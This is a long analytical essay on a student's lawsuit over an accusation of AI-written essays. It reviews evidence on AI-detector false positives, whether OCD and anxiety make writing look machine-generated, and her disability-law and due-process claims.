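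A detector's false positive rate also depends on which labels a university counts as a flag. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "human", "mixed" or "AI". On the 2022 admissions essays, Pangram's false positive rate was 0.1% if only "AI" counted as a flag, but 2.8% if "mixed" counted as well.

The choice of product matters even more. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged 19 of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, 16 of them fiction. An older open-source classifier, trained on output from the 2019 model GPT-2, wrongly flagged about 95% of the human passages in Jabarian and Imas's test at an ordinary cutoff. An accusation based on an AI detector is therefore hard to assess without knowing the product, version and cutoff used.

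### Are detectors biased against non-native writers?

The best-known evidence against detectors is a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. One flagged nearly 98%, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

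The false positives probably arose because writers with a limited vocabulary choose common words, which makes their prose predictable, or low in perplexity. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025) also describes a follow-up experiment in which the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the word choices in the TOEFL essays. False positives fell sharply, so the detectors rated the essays as more human after AI had edited them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, false positives rose.

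This result is now mainly of historical interest for the best commercial detectors. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken TOEFL or a similar test, more often than others. They studied applicants to a competitive master's programme, who probably write better English than the average TOEFL candidate, so a smaller bias could remain among weaker writers.

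Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% on the same documents. Detectors that measured only how predictable the text was flagged nearly everything, while Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, flagged almost nothing.

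Park and colleagues then ran the detectors on the versions that the company's human editors had corrected. The author and the content stayed the same, but one detector's false positive rate rose from 20% to 27% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. Style alone can therefore change some detectors' results. The study didn't include Pangram or GPTZero, so this finding may not apply to them. Research on disabled writers can have the same limitation. For example, the experiment in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019.

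### The Workado order

Detector companies' own accuracy figures deserve less trust than independent tests. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was 53% accurate on general text.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, however, the 53% is the share of AI-written, non-academic texts that the underlying model identified. The model's best overall accuracy on a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic texts was 74.5%, which is poor but better than chance.

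Students in Norway built Workado's model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it only on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98% accuracy figure from the students' tests on academic text and advertised it to people checking marketing copy. Even a correctly measured accuracy figure can mislead if it comes from a different kind of writing, so results on news or novels may not hold for student essays.

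The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Under the terms summarised by the FTC, Workado must not make claims about the effectiveness of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, and must email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). The order binds only Workado and doesn't show that other detectors fail.

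### Do repeated flags prove more?

How much stronger three accusations of AI writing are than one depends on why the errors happen, so even three flags from a detector may not be close to proof.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, and an honest student submits five. If the errors are independent, the student has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of at least one false flag. A university that treats a single flag as grounds for suspicion would suspect about one in 20 such students. But the chance of a false flag on all five essays would be one in 10 billion, so five flags would be very strong evidence of AI use.

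Now suppose that the errors come from the student's style. One honest student in 100 writes in a way that always sets off the detector, and the other 99 never set it off. The false positive rate per essay is still 1%, but the chance that an honest student gets five false flags is now also 1%. After the first flag, the other four add no evidence that the student used AI, because an honest student whose style set off the detector once would set it off every time.

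Each applicant submitted at least five admissions essays, which allows a rough check on whether false flags occur at random or depend on a person's writing style. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero's loosest setting falsely flagged 1.0% of the 2021 essays and at least one essay from 4.7% of applicants. The share of applicants flagged would be 4.9% if the errors were independent and 1% if they came entirely from style. Most false flags therefore seem to have landed on different people more or less at random.

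However, a few honest writers could be flagged every time without changing these totals. If one applicant in 2,000 had a style that always drew a flag, and the rest were flagged at random, the totals would still be 1.0% and 4.7%. An honest student with five flags would almost certainly be one of those few. Because such writers are so rare, five flags from this detector would still be strong evidence that an ordinary student had used AI. The flags would be much weaker evidence if there were independent evidence that the student's style was unusual and very consistent.

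Doe's instructor made the accusations, and a human reader's errors are probably less random than GPTZero's. An instructor who misread Doe's style in the first essay would be likely to misread it again in the next, particularly after accusing her once. The three accusations may therefore be little stronger as evidence than one. An independent second reader with a good record of spotting AI text would have added much more evidence.

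## Do OCD and anxiety make writing look AI-generated?

Nobody seems to have tested whether readers or AI detectors mistake the writing of people with OCD or generalized anxiety disorder for AI writing more often than other people's. Studies of how people with these diagnoses write give the idea little support, and some of their findings are evidence against it. There is a better case that anxiety can make an honest student look evasive, or answer badly, under questioning. But these findings are all about groups, and Doe's older essays would be better evidence of how she writes.

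### What the clinicians are reported to have said

The clinicians' letters aren't public, so outsiders have only the complaint's paraphrase. In the passage that The Independent quotes, the clinicians linked anxiety and OCD to formal writing, meticulous structure, a consistent style and a high degree of organization. They warned that people might mistake these traits for "artificial or dishonest behavior". LegalReader's version also mentions the student's distress under oral questioning and includes the statement that these traits "are not proof of AI misuse".

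That last point is true of anyone's formal tone, with or without a diagnosis. The rest combines three claims that researchers could test separately: that OCD and anxiety make writing more formal and orderly, that readers or software mistake such writing for AI writing, and that anxious people seem dishonest when someone questions them.

It would help to know when the clinicians wrote their letters and whether they had read any of Doe's essays. A letter from early 2025 that described her prose as unusually formal would be fairly strong evidence, because nobody had accused her yet. One written in response to the accusations would be weaker, because the clinician would have known which traits mattered. Treating someone for OCD also doesn't make a clinician an expert on how chatbots write.

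### Do these conditions change how people write?

OCD and anxiety could plausibly make a student's writing look AI-generated. *Obsessive-compulsive Symptoms Prevalence among Medical Students in Four Major Universities, Saudi Arabia* explains that compulsions follow rigid rules. The Yale-Brown scale, the standard checklist of OCD symptoms, includes rereading and rewriting. A student who has to keep rewriting a paragraph until it feels right may end up with very tidy prose. Generalized anxiety could have a similar effect. *Toward Linguistic Recognition of Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Rook, Mazza and colleagues, 2022) describes theories in which people with the disorder need order and predictability, plan carefully and try hard to avoid mistakes.

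The same symptoms can stop someone from writing at all. In *Living with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD)*, a study of South African patients, a 23-year-old woman recalled that at university she had to write down every word a lecturer said, including each "a" and "the", in neat handwriting. This was impossible, so she stopped going to lectures and borrowed other people's notes.

Research on perfectionism, which often accompanies OCD, is similarly mixed. Stoeber, in *Perfectionism and Performance*, defines perfectionism as striving for flawlessness and setting extremely high standards while judging oneself too harshly. In one experiment, perfectionists cared more than other people about an evaluated writing task, but judges rated their work lower. That experiment may not be typical, because Stoeber's review found no consistent link between the self-critical side of perfectionism and worse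 performance. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that perfectionists' writing is reliably more polished.

OCD also takes different forms. Earlier research suggests three or four subtypes of symptoms, according to *Semantic Linkages of Obsessions From an International Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Mobile App* (Feusner, Mohideen and colleagues, 2021). Someone whose compulsions all concern germs may write essays like anybody else's. The press accounts don't describe Doe's symptoms in enough detail to tell whether they involve writing.

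### What studies of their language found

*SMHD* (Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues, 2018) is probably the best large study for this question. The researchers collected Reddit posts by 20,406 people who reported a diagnosis of at least one of nine conditions, including OCD and anxiety disorders, and by 335,952 other users. Each of these other users had posted in at least one of the same forums as the diagnosed user they were matched with. The researchers removed all posts about mental health, which makes the results more relevant to ordinary writing.

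They then counted words with LIWC, a program that sorts words into categories such as pronouns or emotion words, and reported the differences as Cohen's *d*. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

People with OCD (*d* = −0.09) and people with anxiety disorders (−0.06) used slightly less informal language than the comparison users, and both groups wrote slightly longer sentences (0.08 for both). These differences are in the direction Doe's clinicians described, but they are tiny. With a *d* of 0.08, a randomly chosen person with OCD would write longer sentences than a randomly chosen comparison user about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

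The larger differences make the writing look less like AI writing. People with OCD and people with anxiety disorders used more words like "I" and "me" (0.26 and 0.28), and more pronouns overall, whereas chatbots use fewer pronouns. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them were allowed to use a chatbot. Essays by people who relied heavily on the chatbot contained about half as many pronouns as essays by people who didn't have access to it, and more nouns and adjectives.

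Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues (2025), in *MindSET*, found a much bigger difference in the same direction using LIWC's "Analytic" score, which is higher for formal, logical prose. Reddit users with OCD scored far lower than comparison users (*d* = −1.06), as did those with anxiety (−0.99). Abdulhai and colleagues found that chatbot essays score higher than human ones. Taken at face value, these results would mean that people with Doe's diagnoses write much less like a chatbot than other people do.

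I wouldn't put much weight on that result. Mankarious and colleagues describe matching people by number of posts but don't mention matching them by forum, so the comparison users may simply have written more about impersonal subjects such as technology. Their posts were also about a third shorter. Cohan and colleagues, who did take forums into account, don't list the Analytic score among their statistically significant differences. The reference list of the *MindSET* preprint still contains placeholder entries, including a book by "S. Superman", so the paper seems hastily prepared.

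The study by Rook and colleagues is closer to Doe's situation because the writers were university students. Rook and colleagues asked 142 students in the Netherlands to describe their university experience and an anxious moment in it, and measured their anxiety with a standard questionnaire. More anxious students used slightly fewer long words (a correlation of −0.18) and more negations such as "not" and "never" (0.30). Sentence length was almost unrelated to anxiety (−0.03).

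A correlation of −0.18 means that anxiety accounts for only about 3% of the variation in how many long words students used. The researchers also tested 28 features, so one or two would probably have passed the usual significance threshold by chance. Still, there is no sign that anxious students used more long words, which are a common mark of formal prose.

Some of the other research may reflect differences in topic. Lyons, Aksayli and Brewer (2018), in *Mental distress and language use*, found more singular pronouns and more negative emotion words in support forums for OCD and generalized anxiety than in a finance forum. That may be only because people talk about themselves more when they ask for support than when they discuss money.

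The evidence has bigger gaps. All of these studies used personal writing, and someone who writes casually on Reddit may write formally in a college essay. LIWC counts words and can't measure how well an argument is organized, so it can't test two of the four writing traits on the clinicians' list. The studies also don't measure whether people with OCD write in an unusually consistent style from one piece to the next. *Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies that met its criteria, nine of which analysed language.

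There is little sign that OCD or anxiety makes people's writing more formal on average, though such an effect is plausible for some people.

### Do readers or detectors flag such writing more often?

The closest test is about autism. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through the detector that OpenAI built in 2019 to recognise text by its GPT-2 model. Some of the posts came from 13 forums for autistic people, and the rest came from 12 general forums with similar kinds of personal stories.

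The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for length and several other features, posts from the autism forums had 25% higher odds of being flagged. The researchers then dropped posts shorter than 300 words and cut the rest to that length. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds were 50% higher for the autism forums.

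The 50% increase amounts to about five extra false flags per 1,000 posts. If a detector with these false positive rates caught 90% of AI-written texts, a flag would be strong evidence of AI writing for both groups, with a likelihood ratio of 75 for a general user (90 divided by 1.2) and 53 for a user of the autism forums.

It is also unclear whether autism caused the difference. Chambers and Kelley couldn't check anyone's diagnosis, and people in the two sets of forums write about different things. Posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable than the rest, contrary to the usual explanation that autistic writing is more predictable. The detector is also seven years old, and a similar one flagged nearly every human passage in Jabarian and Imas's test. We therefore can't infer from this result how Pangram or GPTZero would treat autistic writers, let alone people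 with OCD.

No comparable test seems to exist for OCD, anxiety, ADHD or dyslexia. The closest evidence on heavy revision comes from Park and colleagues, who compared edited and unedited manuscripts. The more the editors changed, the more the detectors' scores moved, though the shift was large enough to matter in only 7 of the 13 detectors. If compulsive rewriting works at all like professional editing, it could make a student's essay look either more like AI writing or less like it, depending on the detector.

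Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. The Daily Beast's *AI-Written Homework Is Rising. So Are False Accusations* quotes Rua Williams, an autistic professor at Purdue University. Someone who replied to an email from Williams assumed that AI had written it. Williams thinks worried instructors are more likely to suspect people who "naturally use language a bit differently". Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* suggests, citing students, academics and AI developers, that neurodivergent students are among those most at risk of inaccurate accusations. These stories show that such mistakes happen, but not that they happen more often to disabled people, because nobody counted the mistakes made about everyone else.

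A survey of accusations would not settle the question either. KTVZ's *ChatGPT is landing kids in the principal's office* reports a 2023 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, in which half of teachers knew a student at their school who had got into trouble for using AI or being accused of it. But Elizabeth Laird of the Center told Marketplace, in *AI in schools creates greater risk for marginalized students, researchers find* (2023), that students with disabilities are "far more likely" to use generative AI. They would then face more accusations even if teachers judged everyone's writing equally well.

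In a hypothetical example, teachers catch half of all AI-written essays and wrongly accuse 2% of honest students, whether or not the student is disabled. If 40% of disabled students and 20% of other students hand in AI-written essays, teachers will accuse about 21% of the disabled students and 12% of the others. Disabled students are then accused nearly twice as often, even though honest students in both groups face the same 2% risk. Using AI isn't always cheating, and some students use it as an aid for their disability. A useful survey would have to establish who had used AI, and students have a reason to deny it.

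Because a human reader accused Doe, the most useful experiment would test human readers. Researchers could collect essays that students with and without OCD wrote before ChatGPT came out, mix in some AI-written ones, and ask instructors to pick those out without knowing anyone's diagnosis. If instructors wrongly flag about 36% of the essays by students without OCD, as the German lecturers did with human passages, roughly 380 essays from each group would usually be enough to detect a rate of 46% among students with OCD.

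One part of the clinicians' claim already has some support. Formal prose resembles the cues that misled inexperienced readers in the experiment by Russell and colleagues, so such readers would probably be quicker to suspect a very formal writer, whatever the reason for the style.

### Does anxiety make an honest student look dishonest?

People are bad at telling whether someone is lying from how they look and sound. In a 2006 review of experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They disbelieved 39% of true statements.

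Nervousness is a poor sign of lying. A 2003 review by DePaulo and colleagues found that liars seemed slightly tenser than people telling the truth, with a *d* of about 0.27. If you picked one liar and one honest person at random, the liar would seem tenser about 58% of the time. People's ordinary anxiety can easily differ by more than the gap between liars and honest people. An honest student one standard deviation tenser than the average honest person would seem tenser than about three-quarters of liars.

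An accusation also frightens innocent people. The psychologist Paul Ekman used the term "Othello error" for treating an honest person's distress as a sign of guilt, as Othello does with Desdemona. Students with anxiety disorders would seem especially likely to be misjudged this way, though I know of no experiment that compares how honest students with and without OCD or generalized anxiety come across in a misconduct meeting. There is some evidence about autism. In a 2022 study by Lim, Young and Brewer, people who watched recorded interviews rated autistic adults as more deceptive and less credible than non-autistic adults.

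This part of the clinicians' claim therefore looks reasonable, though it matters for Doe only if OSAA drew conclusions from her manner.

Anxiety could also affect what a student says. Trouble concentrating is one of the symptoms doctors use to diagnose generalized anxiety disorder, and Rook and colleagues describe people with the disorder as struggling to respond well to unexpected distress. An unexpected question about why paragraph four uses a certain word would probably be especially hard for them to answer. Students who report more test anxiety also tend to get lower marks. But most of that research is about written exams, and some students may be anxious because they are doing badly.

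Perfectionists respond to pressure in different ways. In experiments that set a high standard for solving anagrams with no solution, the more self-critical perfectionists became distressed and gave up sooner, while those with a healthier kind of perfectionism kept going longer. A university therefore can't tell from a diagnosis alone how badly a particular student will do in a live meeting.

Anxiety could make a poor explanation much weaker evidence of AI use. Suppose, in another invented example, that 60% of students who had AI write an essay can't explain it properly in a meeting, compared with 10% of honest students. A poor explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If anxiety raises the honest students' rate to 30% and the other rate stays the same, the ratio drops to 2. A poor explanation would still be some evidence of AI use, but much less than the person running the meeting might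 think.

### What could show how Doe herself writes?

Studies of groups can't show whether Doe's OCD and anxiety affect how she writes. Even if people with OCD wrote more formally on average, many of them would not, and many people without OCD would. The weak results from Reddit also don't rule out that Doe writes the way her clinicians describe.

The obvious check is to compare the contested essays with writing that is certainly hers. Essays from before ChatGPT came out would be useful if she has kept any, but she may have been in high school then, and students' writing changes a lot in a few years. Essays from supervised exams would be more recent, but a student with an anxiety disorder may write differently in an exam hall than at home with time to revise. The best sample might be a few essays on similar books, written under supervision with her usual accommodations and enough time.

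Someone could then mix her supervised essays with other students' work and AI-written essays, and give them to several experienced readers who don't know who wrote which. If the readers often mistook her supervised essays for AI writing, the style of the contested essays would be very weak evidence against her, because she would write that way whether or not she had used AI. OSAA would then need other evidence, though the result wouldn't prove that she wrote the contested essays.

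The complaint lists stylistic consistency as one of her traits, so her formal tone and careful structure should appear in her other writing too. If her supervised essays were loose and informal, it would be harder to attribute the instructor's suspicion to her diagnoses. The difference could still have innocent causes, such as a new subject or an instructor's feedback.

Drafts might be even more informative. Abdulhai and colleagues took first drafts that 86 university students wrote in 2021 and had three chatbots revise them, using the same expert comments the students had received. They compared the results with the students' own second drafts by measuring how much the mix of words had changed, where 0 means no change. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while those by Claude Haiku, the chatbot that distorted the essays least, averaged about 0.48. Many of GPT-5 mini's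 were above 0.7. Even when the researchers asked only for minimal edits, the chatbots cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

A sudden jump of that size between two of Doe's drafts would therefore suggest that AI had rewritten the text, and a series of small changes would suggest that she had revised it herself. But the benchmark comes from ordinary students, and someone who rewrites compulsively might change far more than they did between the first draft and the last, so it would be important to check the versions in between. If Doe does rewrite compulsively, and used a program that saves earlier versions, she may have an unusually detailed record of how she wrote the essays.

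## What would she have to prove in court?

Doe would not have to prove that she wrote the essays to win, and proving it would not be enough, because all three of her claims are about how the university treated her. Two rely on disability statutes: the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which applies to public bodies, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which applies to bodies that receive federal money. The third relies on procedural due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing before the state takes away a protected interest.

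A federal judge in Michigan must follow the Supreme Court and the published decisions of the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. What Doe has to show depends on the stage of the case. Early on, the judge assumes her factual allegations are true and asks only whether they amount to a plausible claim. Later she needs evidence, and at a trial she would have to show that her version is more likely true than not. News coverage doesn't describe the university's defence on the merits, so one can only predict it from the law and other universities' arguments.

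### The ADA: was she punished because of her disability?

Under the Sixth Circuit's test in *Reinhart v. City of Birmingham, Mich.*, someone suing a public body under the ADA must show that she has a disability, that she is otherwise qualified for the program, and that the body excluded her, denied her the program's benefits or discriminated against her because of the disability.

Doe should be able to show the first two. A disability is a condition that substantially limits a major life activity. Her lawyers chose concentrating, thinking and communicating, which are all on the ADA's list of those activities. Smith (2026), in a law review article, cites a 2018 Sixth Circuit decision that episodic mental conditions can count as disabilities. The university also approved accommodations for her in September 2025, so it would look odd if it now denied that she was disabled. It might argue that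 a student who breaks a course's rules isn't "qualified", but that assumes she broke them.

The main dispute is about the third element. According to the Sixth Circuit's *B.S., et al. v. Carter Cnty. Bd. of Educ* (2025), a plaintiff can meet it by showing either intentional discrimination or a failure to accommodate. Doe alleges both. The Independent quotes her lawyers as writing that staff treated her traits as evidence of guilt and failed to make "disability-informed modifications" to the process.

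Intentional discrimination is hard to prove because a plaintiff has to show that hostility towards disabled people was a significant factor in the decision. In *B.S.*, a school took a student who used a custom wheelchair on a field trip in a bus that couldn't carry the wheelchair. The school needed its only accessible bus for other disabled students. The Sixth Circuit threw out her intentional discrimination claim because the school's reason had nothing to do with her condition.

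Nothing in the published parts of Doe's complaint shows hostility of that kind. The instructor's post about seeing AI everywhere suggests a bias against suspected AI users, not against people with OCD. In another Michigan case, described in Law360's *Mich. Judge Tosses Autistic Man's Bias Suit Against Sheriff*, a federal judge dismissed a job applicant's claim because the applicant hadn't plausibly linked the refusal to hire him to his autism or anxiety. Doe's link is more direct, since she says her disability produced the features that staff held against her. But the university would probably reply that staff punished her for using AI, and that any error was about who wrote the essays.

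An honest mistake about authorship probably isn't intentional discrimination. If an instructor who doesn't know about a student's OCD reads a very orderly essay and wrongly concludes that a chatbot wrote it, the disability may have caused the mistake without being the instructor's reason for acting. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003), an employment case under the ADA. It reasoned that a company that refuses to rehire anyone it dismissed for misconduct is not acting because of a disability, even if an applicant's addiction led to the misconduct.

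The university's position is weaker after Doe handed over her medical documentation, because she can argue that staff then knew of another explanation for her style and still counted the style against her. But if the OSAA coordinator read the clinicians' letters and still thought the evidence pointed to AI, that would look more like a disagreement than discrimination, especially since research gives little support to the idea that OCD makes people's writing more formal.

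Internal emails could change this. A message in which staff treated the diagnosis as an excuse that cheats use would be strong evidence for Doe, as would proof that a student without a disability got better treatment. LCW's *ADA Did Not Require School District to Provide Paid Leave* describes a Sixth Circuit employment case that failed because the plaintiff couldn't name a non-disabled colleague who was treated better. For Doe, that person would be a non-disabled classmate whose essay also resembled AI output but whose denial OSAA accepted.

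### The ADA: did the university refuse an accommodation?

Doe's better route under the ADA is probably the failure to accommodate, because it doesn't require a bad motive. In a law student's case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan (2025), where Doe filed hers, listed what such a plaintiff must show:

1. She is disabled.
2. She is otherwise qualified for the program.
3. The university knew, or had reason to know, about the disability.
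4. She requested an accommodation.
5. The university failed to provide the necessary accommodation.

Doe's request for accommodation could be the weak point in her case. Two days after she sued, the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals decided *G.E. v. Williamson Cnty. Bd. of Educ.* (2026), about a boy with generalized anxiety disorder who missed a lot of school. His mother had told the school about his anxiety, but she hadn't said that his doctors recommended therapy or asked the school to provide any. His claim failed. The court repeated an earlier rule that a university owes a student no accommodation until the student supplies a proper diagnosis and makes a specific request. The opinion is unpublished, so it doesn't bind other judges, but the rule is older than the case.

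Doe supplied a diagnosis, but her approved accommodations were for Great Books 191, and a request for help with coursework isn't automatically a request about a disciplinary meeting. The clinicians' phrase "disability-informed handling" may be too vague to count as an accommodation request. A request for written questions two days before the meeting would be specific enough. In Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer With ADHD Comes Up Short in 6th Cir. Disability Bias Case* (2026), a lawyer who represented himself lost partly because his lawsuit gave no details of the accommodations at issue.

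The timing of Doe's request also matters. Courts generally treat an accommodation as applying only after a student asks for it, so she can't use one to undo an earlier penalty. If Doe asked for written questions before OSAA's meeting, she asked in time. If she asked only after the finding on 10 December, OSAA hadn't refused her anything when it made the finding, but it could still have adapted the appeal and the resubmission of her essays. That may be why her lawsuit puts so much weight on the appeal.

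Even a timely and specific request doesn't entitle a student to the exact accommodation she wants. The Sixth Circuit held in *B.S.* that the school owed the girl only a reasonable accommodation, and that she had to show both that her own proposal was reasonable and that the school's was not. If OSAA offered Doe a longer meeting with breaks and she insisted on an entirely written exchange, she might lose. One judge dissented in *B.S.*, arguing that what counts as reasonable is a question of fact that a court shouldn't settle from the complaint alone.

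The university can also refuse a change that would alter its program too much. The Ninth Circuit (2025), the appeals court for the western states, described a duty to make reasonable modifications that are necessary to avoid discrimination, unless they would fundamentally alter the program. Written questions or extra time would hardly alter a misconduct process fundamentally. But Doe also alleges, in a passage quoted by Reason, that her writing traits "should not be treated as proof of misconduct". The university would probably say that if it couldn't consider how an essay reads, it would have to change how it judges student work. She could more easily defend a narrower request, such as asking OSAA to look for evidence other than style before deciding.

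Courts defer to a university's academic judgement about accommodations. In *Kaltenberger v. Ohio College of Podiatric Medicine* (1998), the Sixth Circuit deferred to a college that wouldn't let a student with ADHD retake a failed exam. That makes sense because deciding what a podiatrist must know takes expertise in podiatry. A court has less reason to defer to OSAA about whether a student answers questions by email or on a video call, since that decision involves much less academic judgement.

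Finally, Doe would have to show that the refusal made a difference. In *G.E.*, the Sixth Circuit required a plaintiff to show that the lack of an accommodation impeded her ability to take part in the program or benefit from it. If OSAA based its decision on the documents and gave little weight to what Doe said in the meeting, a different format might have changed nothing. But if the coordinator wrote that Doe couldn't explain her own essay, the format could have been decisive.

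### How Section 504 differs

Unlike the ADA, Section 504 applies only to programs that receive federal money, as the University of Michigan does. The more important difference is that the ADA bars discrimination "by reason of" a disability, while Section 504 bars discrimination "solely by reason of" it.

Suppose OSAA relied on both a formal tone that came from Doe's OCD and a quotation that doesn't exist in the assigned book, and the quotation alone wouldn't have convinced it. Her disability then made the difference, which could satisfy the ADA. In 2012 the full Sixth Circuit held in *Lewis v. Humboldt Acquisition* that employees suing under the ADA don't have to show that disability was the sole cause. The same claim would probably fail under Section 504, because the invented quotation also contributed and had nothing to do with her disability.

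The word matters less if Doe claims that OSAA refused her an accommodation, since the refusal can itself be the discrimination. If she claims that OSAA punished her for her traits, the university would almost certainly argue that at least one of its reasons was its finding of AI use, so disability was not the only one. Doe would have to answer that the finding itself depended entirely on the traits.

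#### Intent and damages

In *A. J. T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025), the Supreme Court made these claims easier for students to prove in some parts of the country. The case was about a girl with epilepsy whose morning seizures kept her out of school until noon. Her district refused to teach her in the evening, so she got 4.25 hours of teaching a day instead of the usual 6.5. The lower courts rejected her ADA and Section 504 claims because she hadn't shown "bad faith or gross misjudgment", a standard they applied only to claims about education. The justices unanimously held that students don't have to meet a higher standard than other disabled people.

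The decision left open what the ordinary standard should be. The Supreme Court said that appeals courts usually grant an injunction without proof of intent but require intentional discrimination for compensatory damages. Most of those courts accept "deliberate indifference" as proof of intent, which means that the defendant disregarded a strong likelihood of violating someone's federal rights, with or without ill will. Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh doubted that the same words in a statute could require intent for one remedy but not for another, and said they would consider the question in a future case.

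If the judge applies the usual approach, Doe could win an order for a new appeal with accommodations even if nobody at the university meant to discriminate. Damages would depend largely on what OSAA did with her request. Not answering a specific request and a clinician's letter could be deliberate indifference, but considering the request and offering something less probably would not be. It is also unclear how this more lenient test fits with *B.S.*, decided three months before *A.J.T.*, in which the Sixth Circuit required hostility.

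Even if Doe won, her damages might not be large. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), a deaf and legally blind woman sued a physical therapy provider that had refused her a sign language interpreter. The Supreme Court held that she couldn't recover damages for emotional distress under Section 504, because it compared federal funding to a contract, and people who sue for breach of contract can't usually recover for distress. The ADA takes its remedies against public bodies from Section 504, so many lower courts apply *Cummings* to the ADA as well. Doe could seek the cost of retaking a course or income lost through a delayed graduation, but probably not compensation for anxiety or humiliation.

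### Due process: was the decision academic or disciplinary?

The most useful precedent for Doe involves another student who said staff had mistaken symptoms of a disability for cheating. In the Sixth Circuit's *J. Endres v. Ne. Ohio Med. Univ* (2019), a medical student with ADHD had recently changed to a drug that didn't suppress his fidgeting. A camera filmed him repeatedly glancing towards his neighbour's laptop during a 25-question test. He said flashes of light from the screen had distracted him and he couldn't have read it from five feet away. The university dismissed him for cheating.

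A university owes a student more process when it punishes misconduct than when it judges academic performance. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a public school must hear a student's side before suspending the student for misconduct. In *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), it allowed a medical school to dismiss a student for poor clinical performance without a hearing. A witness might help to settle a factual question, such as whether a student took part in a fight, but whether a student is good enough to become a doctor is a matter of expert judgement. For that kind of decision, the university needs only to warn the student and decide carefully.

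The university in *Endres* argued that cheating was an academic matter because honesty is part of being a good doctor. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, pointing out that the same logic would let a medical school treat an alleged assault as academic, since doctors shouldn't hurt people, and so avoid holding a hearing. The court held that a decision is disciplinary when the university has to settle a disputed, objective question about what a student did and could dismiss the student or suspend them for a long time.

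Whether an AI wrote an essay is that kind of question. The University of Michigan would probably answer that recognising AI prose takes a teacher's expertise, which makes the decision academic. It could cite *Eid v. Wayne State University, et al*, in which the Sixth Circuit upheld a ruling that a medical student's dismissal was academic, although he relied on *Endres*. It could also cite the case described in the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *The Doctor Is Out*, in which the court deferred to a medical school that withheld a student's diploma for lack of professionalism after the student was convicted of drunk driving.

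But in the diploma case a criminal court had already established that the student drove drunk, so the school only had to decide what that meant for his career. When OSAA took up Doe's case, nobody had established that she used AI. An expert may help answer a factual question, as a handwriting expert does, without turning it into a question about academic standards. *Endres* favours Doe quite strongly on this point.

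### Did she lose anything that the Constitution protects?

Due process applies only when the state takes away life, liberty or property. Property can include a student's place at a public university, and the Sixth Circuit readily found a property interest when a university dismissed a student or suspended one for two years. Doe was put on probation and told to write a 1,000-word essay, but she remained enrolled. The university's best defence to this claim is probably that she lost nothing the Constitution protects.

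Probation alone is unlikely to be enough, since it doesn't exclude a student from anything. The No Record grade is a better argument for Doe, but a modest one if she lost only the credit for one introductory course. Her claim would be much stronger if the grade or the finding stopped her from graduating, because withholding a degree has much the same effect as a suspension. So it matters a lot whether the university blocked her graduation, as some outlets reported, or only put it at risk.

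She can also argue from the wording of the *Endres* test, which depends on whether the process *could* lead to dismissal or a long suspension, not whether it did. If OSAA had the power to suspend her when it opened the case, she can say she was entitled to a disciplinary hearing from the start. The university would reply that she still has to identify something she lost.

Damage to her reputation won't be enough by itself. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that police who named a man as a shoplifter on a flyer hadn't violated his right to due process, because he had lost only his reputation. Doe hopes to become a physician, and a misconduct finding may well hurt an application to medical school, but a court would probably require more than that possibility.

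### How much process would she be owed?

If Doe did lose something protected, the judge would apply the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about cutting off disability benefits. The test weighs three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce an error and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and how much of a burden those safeguards would place on the government.

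The risk of error favours Doe most. Most people are poor at recognising AI writing, and text that an AI generates from a student's own outline will tend to resemble her essay whether or not she wrote it herself. Checking with an independent reader or a set of written questions would cost very little. The university would stress the modest penalty, OSAA's caseload and its meeting with her. For a penalty this light, the Constitution may require only notice, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond.

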